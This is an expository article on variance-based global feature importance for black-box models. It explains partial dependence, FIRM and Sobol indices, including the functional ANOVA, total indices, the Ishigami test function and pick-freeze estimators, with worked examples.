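# Variance-based global feature importance for black-box models: Sobol indices, partial dependence spread and FIRM

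## What does it mean to say that a feature explains variance in a model's predictions?

Variance-based feature importance methods measure how much each input, or feature, of a predictive model contributes to the variation in the model's predictions. For example, a bank may have a model that predicts a credit score from a customer's income, age and debts. An analyst lets these features vary as they do across the bank's customers, measures how widely the predictions spread, and works out how much of that spread is associated with each feature. Three scores of this kind are the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve, the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), and the Sobol indices, which come from the study of computer simulations. All three use much the same mathematics, mostly averages and variances.

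### The model as a function

A trained model is a function $f$, called the prediction function, that takes values for the features $X_1, \dots, X_d$ and returns a number. For a regression model, this number is the predicted quantity, such as a price. For a classifier, it can be the probability of one class or the logarithm of its odds.

A linear model's prediction function fits on one line. A random forest averages hundreds of decision trees, and nobody can usefully read the resulting function. The same is true of a neural network. Such models are usually called black boxes. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) also uses the term for models whose inner workings are open to inspection but too complex for a person to follow.

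A black-box method only queries the model. The analyst supplies a row of feature values and gets a prediction back, as often as the budget allows, without reading weights or tree splits or retraining the model. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, require only that the model return predictions on new data, so their score also works for an ensemble of quite different models whose built-in importance scores have no common scale. The mathematician I. M. Sobol', after whom Sobol indices are named, called their definition "more or less evident" in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (2001) and credited the breakthrough to an algorithm that needed only values of $f$.

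A model can make predictions for inputs that describe no real person. An epidemiologist cannot rerun a patient's life at a lower weight, but can change the weight in the patient's record and compute a new prediction. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) builds a method on the fact that researchers with clinical registry data cannot query the real mechanism but can query a model fitted to those data as often as they like. These queries primarily reveal how the model behaves.

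Those questions can be local or global. A local question concerns one point, such as why this applicant got this score, or how fast the prediction changes if income rises slightly from its present value. The derivative of $f$ at that point is the classical tool for the second question. A global question concerns the whole range of cases that the model may meet. Local and global answers can differ completely. Take $f(x) = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$. The derivative is zero at $x = 0$, so a local analysis there finds no influence, even though $x$ alone moves the prediction between 0 and 1. Variance-based importance is global. It gives one number per feature for the whole population of cases, and that number may not describe any individual case very well.

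### Which variance?

The variance of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The relevant variance here is that of the predictions, $\operatorname{Var} f(X)$. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, explicitly treat the fitted model as a fixed function, so the predictions vary only because the features do. This variance excludes any differences in the model that would come from training on a different sample.

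$\operatorname{Var} f(X)$ is computed from the model's predictions alone, without the true outcome $Y$, so it does not measure the model's error. This differs from $R^2$, the everyday meaning of "variance explained", which compares predictions with true outcomes. An analyst could compute $\operatorname{Var} f(X)$ and divide it among the features without having seen a true outcome, whether the model predicts well or terribly.

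Variance reduces a whole distribution of predictions to a single number, which loses some information. Scholbeck and colleagues report this as a common criticism of variance-based methods. But variance has the advantage that it can be split up by an exact rule.

### The law of total variance

Pick one feature, $X_j$. The law of total variance holds for any function with a finite variance and any distribution of the features:

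$$\operatorname{Var} f(X) = \operatorname{Var}\big(E[f(X) \mid X_j]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_j)\big].$$

If we group the cases by their value of $X_j$, then $E[f(X) \mid X_j]$ is the mean prediction within a group, and $\operatorname{Var}(E[f(X) \mid X_j])$ measures how far apart the group means are. $\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_j)$ is the spread of predictions within one group, where only the other features vary, and $E[\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_j)]$ is its average over the groups. The total variance of the predictions, $\operatorname{Var}(f(X))$, is the sum of the variance between groups and the average variance within them.

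The proof starts by splitting a prediction's difference from the overall mean into two parts: its difference from its own group's mean, and that group mean's difference from the overall mean. When we square this sum and average over all cases, the cross term drops out because the differences from the group mean average to zero within every group.

To illustrate the rule, let $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, where each feature is 0 or 1 and the four possible rows are equally likely.

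| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |

The mean prediction is 2. The squared distances from it are 4, 1, 1 and 4, so the total variance is 2.5.

We can now group the rows by $x_1$. The rows with $x_1 = 0$ have predictions 0 and 1, with mean 0.5; the rows with $x_1 = 1$ have predictions 3 and 4, with mean 3.5. Both group means lie 1.5 from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is $1.5^2 = 2.25$. Within each group, both predictions lie 0.5 from the group mean, so the variance is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. These two parts always add up to the total variance, which here is 2.5.

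Grouping by $x_2$ instead gives group means of 1.5 and 2.5, a variance between groups of 0.25, and 2.25 left over inside the groups.

So $x_1$ explains 2.25 of the 2.5, or 90%, and $x_2$ explains 10%. "Explains" has only an arithmetical sense here. Vannucci describes it as the expected reduction in variance from fixing an input's value. Fixing $x_1$ would reduce the variance of the predictions by 2.25 on average, from 2.5 to 0.25. Sobol's first-order index is the fraction of variance explained, which is the variance of the group means divided by the total variance.

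The coefficients in $f$ are in the ratio 3 to 1, but the shares of variance are in the ratio 9 to 1 because variance is a squared quantity. The standard deviations of the group means, 1.5 and 0.5, are again in the ratio 3 to 1. Both scales rank the features in the same order, but the variance scale makes the leading feature look more dominant. The two shares add up to 100% because $f$ is a sum of a part for $x_1$ and a part for $x_2$, and because the two features are independent. If $f$ also contained an interaction, such as a term in $x_1 x_2$ that no sum of separate effects can reproduce, the two shares would add up to less than 100%.

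A feature's share also depends on whether we divide by the variance of the predictions or of the real outcomes. Suppose the real outcome is $f$ plus random noise with a variance of 2.5, unrelated to the features. The outcomes then have a variance of 5, and $x_1$ accounts for 45% of it, while it still accounts for 90% of the variance of the predictions. Vannucci divides by the variance of $f$ so that the index keeps its meaning however noisy the data are.

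### Averaging out the other features

The group mean $E[f(X) \mid X_j]$ depends only on $X_j$ because it averages over the other features. Another way to average over them starts with a single row.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how a model's prediction for one row of data changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues introduced ICE curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2014). In a medical setting, the curve shows how one patient's predicted risk changes with a single feature (*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, 2026). The average of the ICE curves for all rows is the partial dependence (PD) curve, an older idea from the statistician Jerome Friedman. To compute it, a program copies the dataset, sets the feature to the same value in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for each value.

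Three rows are enough to do this by hand. Imagine a model that predicts the monthly rent of a flat, in hundreds of euros, from its number of rooms $r$ and its distance $k$ from the city centre in kilometres:

$$f(r, k) = 4 + 3r - rk.$$

In the data, flat A has one room and is in the centre, flat B has two rooms and is 1 km out, and flat C has three rooms and is 2 km out. Each flat's row in the table is its ICE curve for the number of rooms, and an asterisk marks the flat's actual number of rooms.

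| | 1 room | 2 rooms | 3 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A (0 km) | 7* | 10 | 13 |
| Flat B (1 km) | 6 | 8* | 10 |
| Flat C (2 km) | 5 | 6 | 7* |
| PD curve (column mean) | 6 | 8 | 10 |

An extra room adds 3 to the predicted rent in the centre and 1 to the predicted rent 2 km away, so the ICE curves have different slopes. The PD curve averages these curves and rises by a constant 2 per room.

Each of the same three flats has a different number of rooms, so each group mean in the law of total variance is a single flat's prediction. The mean is 7 for one room (flat A), 8 for two rooms (flat B) and 7 for three rooms (flat C). The PD curve rises from 6 to 10, while the group means vary only between 7 and 8.

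The difference lies in which values of $k$ enter the average. Write $X_{-j}$ for all the features other than $X_j$. The PD curve at a value $t$ is

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(t) = E\big[f(t, X_{-j})\big],$$

where $X_{-j}$ follows its distribution in the data as a whole, whatever $t$ may be. This is marginal averaging. The group mean is

$$m_j(t) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_j = t\big],$$

where $X_{-j}$ follows its distribution among the cases that really have $X_j = t$. This is conditional averaging, and FIRM rests on it.

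When the features are independent, the two averages coincide, because the other features have the same distribution in every group and so get the same weights in both. For example, in the model $3x_1 + x_2$, setting $x_1 = 0$ in all four rows gives predictions of 0, 1, 0 and 1, whose mean is 0.5, the same as the group mean found before. In the rent data, the larger flats are farther out, so the two averages differ. The variance of the PD curve also can't be read as a share of the total variance, since it is about 2.67, twelve times the variance of the predictions for the three real flats, which is about 0.22. The law of total variance rules this out only for conditional averages.

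Researchers have disagreed from the start about which average to use. Friedman considered both in *Greedy function approximation* (2001) and preferred the marginal one, because conditional averaging mixes the effect of a feature on $f$ with apparent effects that come solely from its association with other features, as happens with the rooms and the distance here. In *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009) argued for including those associations. They reasoned that if a change in one feature tends to bring a change in another, the resulting effect on the prediction is part of the first feature's importance. A practical concern with the marginal average is that six of the nine predictions in the rent table are for flats that are not in the data, such as a three-room flat in the centre, and a model's output for such combinations may have little to do with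 any real rent.

The disagreement seems to come less from a dispute over facts than from asking two different questions. According to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), marginal sampling describes how the model responds when somebody changes a feature, while conditional sampling describes effects within the distribution of the data. If somebody edits the number of rooms in a listing but keeps the address, the prediction follows an ICE curve, and the average across listings follows the PD curve. Comparing the model's predictions for the one-room and three-room flats actually on the market gives 7 for both.

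### Two lines of work

These ideas developed separately in sensitivity analysis and machine learning. Sensitivity analysis came from engineers and scientists who wanted to know which inputs drove the results of their computer simulations. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, which appeared in English in 1993, proved that a function can be broken into pieces that each involve one, two or more features, and gave a random-sampling algorithm for estimating how much each group of features matters. Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, added an index for a feature's total effect, including interactions. In machine learning, Friedman proposed the PD curve in 2001 to help interpret the tree-based models he introduced in the same paper. Zien and colleagues followed with FIRM in 2009, and in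 2018 Greenwell and colleagues turned the PD curve into a score by measuring how far it departs from a flat line. Scholbeck and colleagues complain that much of this was rediscovery. The decomposition behind Sobol's indices goes back to Wassily Hoeffding's work in 1948, and they see the PD curve as a redevelopment of the same approach. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, still describe explainable AI and the modelling of simulators as largely separate fields. But Vannucci's estimator of the first-order index, from October 2026, in effect uses a PD curve. It sets a feature to each value on a grid, averages the model's predictions over the other features, and divides the variance of those averages by the variance of all the predictions.

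## How do Sobol indices divide a model's variance into main effects and interactions?

The law of total variance separates one feature's part of the variance from the rest, but the rest still mixes the effects of the other features with all the interactions. The functional ANOVA separates these by expressing the prediction function as a sum of terms, one for each feature and one for each combination of features. When the features are independent, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the predictions. A Sobol index is the variance of one or more of these terms as a fraction of the variance of the predictions.

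Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol’ indices*, traces analysis of variance (ANOVA) to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie, which dealt with measurements on a finite grid of experimental settings. In 1969, Sobol' arrived at Hoeffding's more general version, which applies to functions, by expanding a function into a series of simple step functions and then grouping the terms that involve the same features.

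The theorem requires that the features be independent and the predictions have finite variance, as *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (Da Veiga, 2021) states explicitly. Predictions usually have finite variance, but features are often dependent, and the argument below does not work when they are.

### Averaging and subtracting

We can illustrate the construction with a small example from *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023). According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 3% of people immunised against measles catch it if exposed. Suppose that 90% of people without immunity catch it if exposed, and that nobody catches it without exposure. A model that predicts the risk of infection from two yes-or-no features, exposure and immunity, then predicts 0 for unexposed people, whether or not they are immune, 0.90 for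 exposed people without immunity, and 0.03 for exposed people with immunity. For simplicity, we assume that all four combinations of the features are equally likely, which makes the two features independent.

The constant is the mean prediction, $f_0 = E[f(X)]$. Here it is $0.93 / 4 = 0.2325$.

The main effect of a feature is the mean prediction at each of its values, minus the constant:

$$f_j(X_j) = E[f(X) \mid X_j] - f_0.$$

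Exposed people have a mean predicted risk of 0.465 and unexposed people have a risk of 0, so the main effect of exposure is $+0.2325$ for exposed people and $-0.2325$ for unexposed people. The main effect of immunity is $+0.2175$ for people without immunity and $-0.2175$ for people with it.

The pairwise interaction is what remains of the mean prediction for two features together, after we subtract the constant and both main effects:

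$$f_{jk}(X_j, X_k) = E[f(X) \mid X_j, X_k] - f_0 - f_j(X_j) - f_k(X_k).$$

This model has only two features, so $E[f(X) \mid X_j, X_k]$ is the prediction itself. For an exposed person without immunity, the interaction is $0.90 - 0.2325 - 0.2325 - 0.2175 = 0.2175$.

| | Constant | Exposure | Immunity | Interaction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not immune | 0.2325 | −0.2325 | +0.2175 | −0.2175 | 0 |
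| Not exposed, immune | 0.2325 | −0.2325 | −0.2175 | +0.2175 | 0 |
| Exposed, not immune | 0.2325 | +0.2325 | +0.2175 | +0.2175 | 0.90 |
| Exposed, immune | 0.2325 | +0.2325 | −0.2175 | −0.2175 | 0.03 |

Without the interaction column, the sum for an unexposed, immune person would be $-0.2175$, which is not a valid probability. The interaction arises because immunity matters only for people exposed to the virus.

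With more features, the procedure continues in the same way. For any set $A$ of features,

$$f_A(X_A) = E[f(X) \mid X_A] - \sum_{B \subsetneq A} f_B(X_B),$$

where the sum runs over all the smaller sets inside $A$, including the empty set, whose piece is $f_0$. The principle, in the account of Mase and colleagues, is that a set of features gets no credit for anything that a smaller set inside it can explain. When $A$ contains every feature, $E[f(X) \mid X_A]$ is simply $f(X)$, so the pieces add up to the prediction exactly.

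### Why the variances add up

Every piece except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own features, whatever values its other features have. In the table, the interaction is $+0.2175$ for half of the exposed people and $-0.2175$ for the other half, so it averages to zero among the exposed. It also averages to zero among the unexposed, the immune and the non-immune.

For a main effect this is immediate, since we have subtracted the mean. For a pair, we hold $X_j$ fixed and average over $X_k$:

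$$E[f_{jk} \mid X_j] = \underbrace{E[f(X) \mid X_j] - f_0 - f_j(X_j)}_{=\,0} - E[f_k(X_k) \mid X_j].$$

The first three terms cancel by the definition of $f_j$. The last term is zero because $X_k$ is independent of $X_j$, so $f_k$ has mean zero at every value of $X_j$. If the two features were correlated, $f_k$ could have a nonzero mean at some values of $X_j$, and this step would fail. The result for larger sets follows by induction.

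Any two different pieces, $f_A$ and $f_B$, are uncorrelated. One of the two sets must contain a feature that the other lacks, say $X_j$ in $A$ but not in $B$. If we hold every feature except $X_j$ fixed, $f_B$ is constant and $f_A$ averages to zero over $X_j$, so their product also averages to zero. This is true wherever we hold the other features, so $E[f_A f_B] = 0$.

The variance of the predictions is the mean square of $f - f_0$, which is the sum of all the non-constant pieces. Squaring that sum gives the square of each piece plus many cross products, and the cross products all average to zero. What remains is

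$$\operatorname{Var} f(X) = \sum_{A \neq \emptyset} V_A, \qquad V_A = \operatorname{Var} f_A(X_A).$$

In the measles example, the variances are 0.0541 for exposure, 0.0473 for immunity and 0.0473 for the interaction. They add up to 0.1487, the variance of the four predictions. So exposure alone accounts for about 36% of the variance, immunity alone for 32%, and the interaction for 32%.

Sobol′ reasoned in the opposite direction, taking the zero averages as the definition of the decomposition and deriving the formulas for the pieces from them. With independent features only one set of pieces meets that condition, as Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, point out. This matters because a formula can be misleading about what is an interaction. If $X_2$ and $X_3$ both have mean 1, then

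$$X_2 X_3 = 1 + (X_2 - 1) + (X_3 - 1) + (X_2 - 1)(X_3 - 1),$$

so the product contains two main effects as well as an interaction.

### First-order, second-order, closed and total indices

The Sobol index $S_A$ is $V_A$ divided by $\operatorname{Var} f(X)$. These indices are never negative and sum to 1 over all non-empty sets of features.

The first-order index is the share of a single main effect:

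$$S_j = \frac{V_j}{\operatorname{Var} f(X)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(E[f(X) \mid X_j])}{\operatorname{Var} f(X)}.$$

The second-order index is the share of a pairwise interaction, without the two main effects:

$$S_{jk} = \frac{V_{jk}}{\operatorname{Var} f(X)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(E[f(X) \mid X_j, X_k])}{\operatorname{Var} f(X)} - S_j - S_k.$$

The closed index of a set $A$ adds up everything that happens inside the set, main effects and interactions alike:

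$$S_A^{\mathrm{clo}} = \sum_{\emptyset \neq B \subseteq A} S_B = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(E[f(X) \mid X_A])}{\operatorname{Var} f(X)}.$$

The total index of $A$ adds up every piece that involves at least one feature in $A$. Only the pieces made up entirely of other features, $X_{-A}$, are missing, so

$$T_A = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} S_B = 1 - S_{-A}^{\mathrm{clo}} = \frac{E[\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-A})]}{\operatorname{Var} f(X)}.$$

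The last step applies the law of total variance again, this time grouping the cases by all the features outside $A$. For a single feature, $T_j$ is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when we know every feature except $X_j$. Owen calls the closed index "lower" and the total index "upper", which matches the inequality $S_A^{\mathrm{clo}} \le T_A$.

With three features, the closed index of $X_1$ and $X_2$ together is $S_1 + S_2 + S_{12}$. Their total index also includes $S_{13}$, $S_{23}$ and $S_{123}$, which makes it $1 - S_3$. Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2026) prove in *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening* that a closed index is 1 exactly when the features in the set determine the prediction, and 0 exactly when the mean prediction is the same whatever values they take. Features that leave the mean unchanged can still affect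 the prediction, as the next example shows.

A model with $d$ features has $2^d - 1$ indices $S_A$, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten. Practitioners rarely go beyond pairs, because of the computing time and because a five-way interaction is hard to interpret. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) gives this as the reason Homma and Saltelli introduced the total index $T_j$. Practitioners usually report both $S_j$ and $T_j$ for each feature. The difference $T_j - S_j$ is the share of the variance due to all interactions involving $X_j$.

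### Features that act only in combination

Consider the function

$$f = X_1 + 2 X_2 X_3,$$

where the three features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The constant is 0. The main effect of $X_1$ is $X_1$ itself, with variance 1. For $X_2$, the mean prediction is $E[f \mid X_2] = 2 X_2 \cdot E[X_3] = 0$ at every value, so $X_2$ has no main effect, and by symmetry neither does $X_3$. The product $2 X_2 X_3$ is therefore a pure interaction here. Its variance is $4 \cdot E[X_2^2] \cdot E[X_3^2] = 4$. The total variance is 5, and the second-order index $S_{23}$ is 0.8.

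| | First-order index $S_j$ | Total index $T_j$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 0.2 | 1.8 |

$X_1$ is the only feature that matters in the first-order column, but it matters least in the total column. $X_2$ can be influential despite a first-order index of zero because it determines the direction of $X_3$'s effect. Suppose $X_2$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The prediction rises with $X_3$ when $X_2$ is $+1$ and falls with $X_3$ when $X_2$ is $-1$. The mean prediction is 0 in both cases, but without knowing $X_2$ we can't tell whether increasing $X_3$ raises or lowers the prediction. Sobol′ gives a similar example from chemistry, where the amounts of two elements may each matter little on their own if the important substances are compounds of both.

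The sums in the last row follow a general rule, which Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, write out. First-order indices leave out all the interactions, while total indices count an interaction among $|A|$ features $|A|$ times, once for each of them:

$$\sum_j S_j = 1 - \sum_{|A| \ge 2} S_A \le 1, \qquad \sum_j T_j = \sum_{A \neq \emptyset} |A| \, S_A \ge 1.$$

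Both sums equal 1 if and only if every interaction has zero variance, in which case the function is additive, a sum of functions of one feature each. Otherwise, neither column of indices divides the variance among the features. Total indices of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, for example, sum to 1.8 because they count each interaction once for every feature in it. Shapley effects avoid this double counting by splitting each interaction equally among its members. The sum of the total indices is still useful as the average number of features per piece, weighted by variance, which Owen calls the mean dimension. Here it is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 1.8$.

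A total index of zero is much stronger evidence that the model ignores a feature than a first-order index of zero. $T_j$ is proportional to the average of $\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-j})$, and a variance can't be negative. If the average is zero, the variance must be zero at practically every setting of the other features, so changing $X_j$ doesn't change the model's output. Conversely, if $f$ doesn't depend on $X_j$, all those variances are zero and so is $T_j$. The only exception is inputs that have probability zero. If every customer in the analyst's distribution is an adult, a total index of zero for age proves that age makes no difference among adults, but the model could still respond to the age of a child.

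### The Ishigami function

Ishigami and Homma proposed a function of three features in 1990 that has since become a standard test for sensitivity analysis software:

$$f = \sin X_1 + 7 \sin^2 X_2 + 0.1 \, X_3^4 \sin X_1,$$

with each feature independent and uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. It is far from linear, but all its pieces have exact formulas. OpenTURNS's *The Ishigami function*, part of the documentation of a software library for uncertainty analysis, lists their variances.

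The mean of $\sin X_1$ is 0 and the mean of $\sin^2 X_2$ is one half, so the constant is 3.5. The mean of $X_3^4$ is $\pi^4/5$, about 19.5. Averaging over $X_2$ and $X_3$ therefore turns the two terms with $\sin X_1$ into a main effect of about $2.95 \sin X_1$, with a variance of 4.346. The main effect of $X_2$ is $7 \sin^2 X_2 - 3.5$, with a variance of 6.125. $X_3$ has no main effect, because $\sin X_1$ averages to zero whatever $X_3$ is. The only interaction is

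$$f_{13} = 0.1 \left( X_3^4 - \frac{\pi^4}{5} \right) \sin X_1,$$

with a variance of 3.374. The total variance is 13.845.

| | First-order index $S_j$ | Total index $T_j$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.314 | 0.558 |
| $X_2$ | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 0.244 |

$X_3$ controls how strongly $X_1$ affects the prediction. As $X_1$ varies, the prediction swings by only about 1 in either direction when $X_3$ is near zero, but by more than 10 when $X_3$ is near $\pi$. $X_2$ does not interact with the other inputs, so its first-order and total indices are equal. $X_2$ ranks first by the first-order index, while $X_1$ ranks first by the total index.

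Published values for this function sometimes differ because two versions are in use. *Ishigami Function*, from the UQTestFuns collection of test functions, lists one with the coefficient 0.1 and one with 0.05. With 0.05, the total variance falls to 8.917, the total index of $X_1$ drops to 0.313 and that of $X_2$ rises to 0.687, so $X_2$ has both the largest main effect index and the largest total index.

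Neither version has interactions beyond pairs, and trained models may often come close to that. Sobol′ proved that if we keep only the pieces with up to a certain number of features, the mean squared error, as a fraction of the variance, equals the sum of the indices we dropped. In his own example, a product of eight factors with one feature each, the main effects account for about 78% of the variance and the pairs for another 20%, which leaves about 2% for all the larger sets. For fitted models, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) reports that main effects and pairs reproduced the predictions of four families of models with an $R^2$ above 0.8 on every dataset tested. Pairs therefore seem a good place to start looking for interactions, but larger ones could still be present, since an $R^2$ of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance in the predictions unexplained.

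### Learning a feature and fixing a feature

The first-order index is useful for deciding which feature to measure. Suppose an engineer doesn't know the inputs of a simulation exactly and can measure only one of them. The best choice is the feature with the highest $S_j$, since learning its value reduces the variance of the prediction the most on average. In the Ishigami function, learning $X_2$ reduces the variance from 13.8 to 7.7 on average, and learning $X_1$ reduces it to 9.5. Learning $X_3$ doesn't reduce it on average.

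Learning $X_3$ leaves the variance unchanged only on average, because decreases at some values of $X_3$ exactly offset increases at others. If $X_3$ is 0, the variance falls to 6.6. If it is $\pi$, the variance rises to about 64, because the prediction then depends very strongly on $X_1$.

The rule also fails if the engineer can measure two features and picks the two with the highest first-order indices. In $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, the best single feature is $X_1$, which removes 20% of the variance. Adding either $X_2$ or $X_3$ to it removes nothing more, while $X_2$ and $X_3$ together would remove 80%. To choose a pair, the engineer should compare the closed index of each pair.

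Researchers also use Sobol indices to rank the features of machine-learning models. In *Interpretable Machine Learning of Halo Gas Density Profiles*, Sorini, Bose and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on simulated galaxies to predict the gas density in a galaxy's halo, the much larger clump of matter around it. Of the six features, the total mass of the halo and the gas mass of the central galaxy mattered most in all the simulations, and the properties of the stars and the central black hole generally mattered less. The ranking is informative, but we can't read the indices as separate shares of the variance, because features like these are not independent. Heavier haloes, for example, tend to contain heavier galaxies.

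We use the total index for a different purpose, to decide whether we can fix a feature at one value. If $T_j = 0$, we can do so without any loss. If $T_j$ is small but not zero, the loss depends on the value we choose. Let $\delta(t)$ be the mean squared error from replacing $X_j$ with $t$ in every case, divided by the variance of the predictions. Sobol′ proved that $\delta(t) \ge T_j$ for every $t$. This holds because the prediction after the replacement depends only on the other features, and even the best such prediction, $E[f(X) \mid X_{-j}]$, has an error of $T_j$ on this scale.

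If we draw $t$ at random from the distribution of $X_j$, the error averages $2T_j$. This is because, for any setting of the other features, the original prediction and the new one are like two independent draws from the same distribution, and the squared difference between two such draws averages twice their variance. Sobol' also showed that, for a random $t$, the error stays below $3T_j$ with probability at least one half and below $11T_j$ with probability at least 90%. With a total index of 0.001, the second bound is about 1% of the variance.

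Using the first-order index to decide which inputs to fix can cause large errors, as the Ishigami function shows. Since $S_3 = 0$, an analyst might conclude that $X_3$ is irrelevant and set it to 0, the middle of its range. This removes the interaction with $X_1$ and shrinks the main effect of $X_1$ from $2.95 \sin X_1$ to $\sin X_1$. The resulting error is 38% of the variance. The best fixed value, about 2.1, reduces it to 24%, which is the total index of $X_3$.

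## How are Sobol indices computed for a black-box model, and at what cost?

The measles model has two yes-or-no features, so we could compute every average we needed from four queries. A model with ten continuous features has too many possible inputs to query them all, so we estimate its Sobol indices from a sample of predictions.

The most literal method is a double loop. To estimate the first-order index $S_j$, we draw a value of $X_j$, average the model's predictions over $n$ random draws of the other features, repeat this for many values of $X_j$, and take the variance of the averages. Noise in each average adds to that variance. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows that this makes the estimate too high by $(1 - S_j)/n$ on average. With ten draws per value, a feature with no main effect would get an index of about 0.1. A larger $n$ reduces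 the bias but leaves fewer values of $X_j$ for the same number of model calls.

### The pick-freeze design

The pick-freeze design replaces each inner average with a single pair of predictions. The two rows in a pair share the value of $X_j$ (the "frozen" feature), and we draw all their other features separately. Once we know $X_j$, the two predictions $f$ and $f'$ are independent and have the same mean, $m_j(X_j)$, so their product averages $m_j(X_j)^2$. Averaging over $X_j$ as well gives

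$$\operatorname{Cov}(f, f') = E[m_j(X_j)^2] - f_0^2 = \operatorname{Var}(E[f(X) \mid X_j]) = V_j.$$

To get such pairs for every feature, we draw two independent samples, $A$ and $B$, each with $N$ rows and one column per feature. For each feature we then build a hybrid matrix $A_B^{(j)}$, which is a copy of $A$ with column $j$ taken from $B$. Each hybrid row shares only $X_j$ with the same row of $B$, and comparing the model's outputs on these pairs gives the first-order index. It shares every feature except $X_j$ with the same row of $A$, and comparing the outputs on those pairs gives the total index. Swapping columns is valid only if the features are independent, since otherwise the hybrid rows can contain combinations of values that never occur.

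Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, describe an R package that uses two formulas by default. The first, which Saltelli and colleagues published in 2010, estimates the first-order index:

$$\hat S_j = \frac{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{v=1}^{N} f(B)_v \left[ f(A_B^{(j)})_v - f(A)_v \right]}{\widehat{\operatorname{Var}} f(X)}.$$

Here $f(B)_v$ is the prediction for row $v$ of $B$. This row shares only $X_j$ with the hybrid row, so the product of their predictions averages $V_j + f_0^2$. It shares no inputs with row $v$ of $A$, so the product of $f(B)_v$ and $f(A)_v$ averages $f_0^2$. The difference between the two averages is $V_j$.

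The second formula, from a 1999 paper by Jansen, estimates the total index:

$$\hat T_j = \frac{\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{v=1}^{N} \left[ f(A)_v - f(A_B^{(j)})_v \right]^2}{\widehat{\operatorname{Var}} f(X)}.$$

The two rows have independent values of $X_j$ and are otherwise identical. As with the randomly chosen fixed value in the previous section, the squared difference between the model's outputs is on average twice the variance, so half of it estimates $\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-j})$ at the values the two rows share. Averaging these estimates over all pairs of rows estimates $E[\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-j})]$, the numerator of $T_j$.

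### Four rows by hand

Take the earlier function $f = X_1 + 2X_2X_3$ and let each feature be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The true first-order indices are 0.2, 0 and 0, and the true total indices are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Suppose we draw these four rows for each sample:

| Row | $A$ | $B$ | $f(A)$ | $f(B)$ | $f(A_B^{(1)})$ | $f(A_B^{(2)})$ | $f(A_B^{(3)})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | −1 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
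| 2 | −1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | −1, −1, +1 | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | 1 | −3 | −3 | 1 |

For example, the first hybrid row for $X_2$ is $(+1, -1, -1)$, with a prediction of $1 + 2 = 3$. The eight predictions for $A$ and $B$ have a mean of 0 and a variance of 5.

For the total index of $X_2$, the differences between the hybrid and $A$ are 4, 0, −4 and 0. Their squares sum to 32, and dividing by $2N = 8$ gives 4, so $\hat T_2 = 4/5 = 0.8$. The same calculation gives 0.2 for $X_1$ and 0.8 for $X_3$. All three estimates happen to equal the true values.

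For the first-order index of $X_2$, we multiply the same differences by $f(B)$, which gives −12, 0, 4 and 0. Their average is −2, so $\hat S_2 = -0.4$. The estimate for $X_3$ is also −0.4, and the one for $X_1$ is 0.6. These estimates are poor, as expected from four rows, and two are negative, which a share of variance can't be.

### Counting the model calls

The design needs $N$ predictions for $A$, $N$ for $B$ and $N$ for each of the $d$ hybrids, or $N(d+2)$ in total. For 10 features and $N = 1{,}000$, this is 12,000 model calls, which give both indices for every feature. Computing only the total indices takes 11,000 calls, because it doesn't require the predictions for $B$. According to the tutorial *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025), $N$ can be a few thousand.

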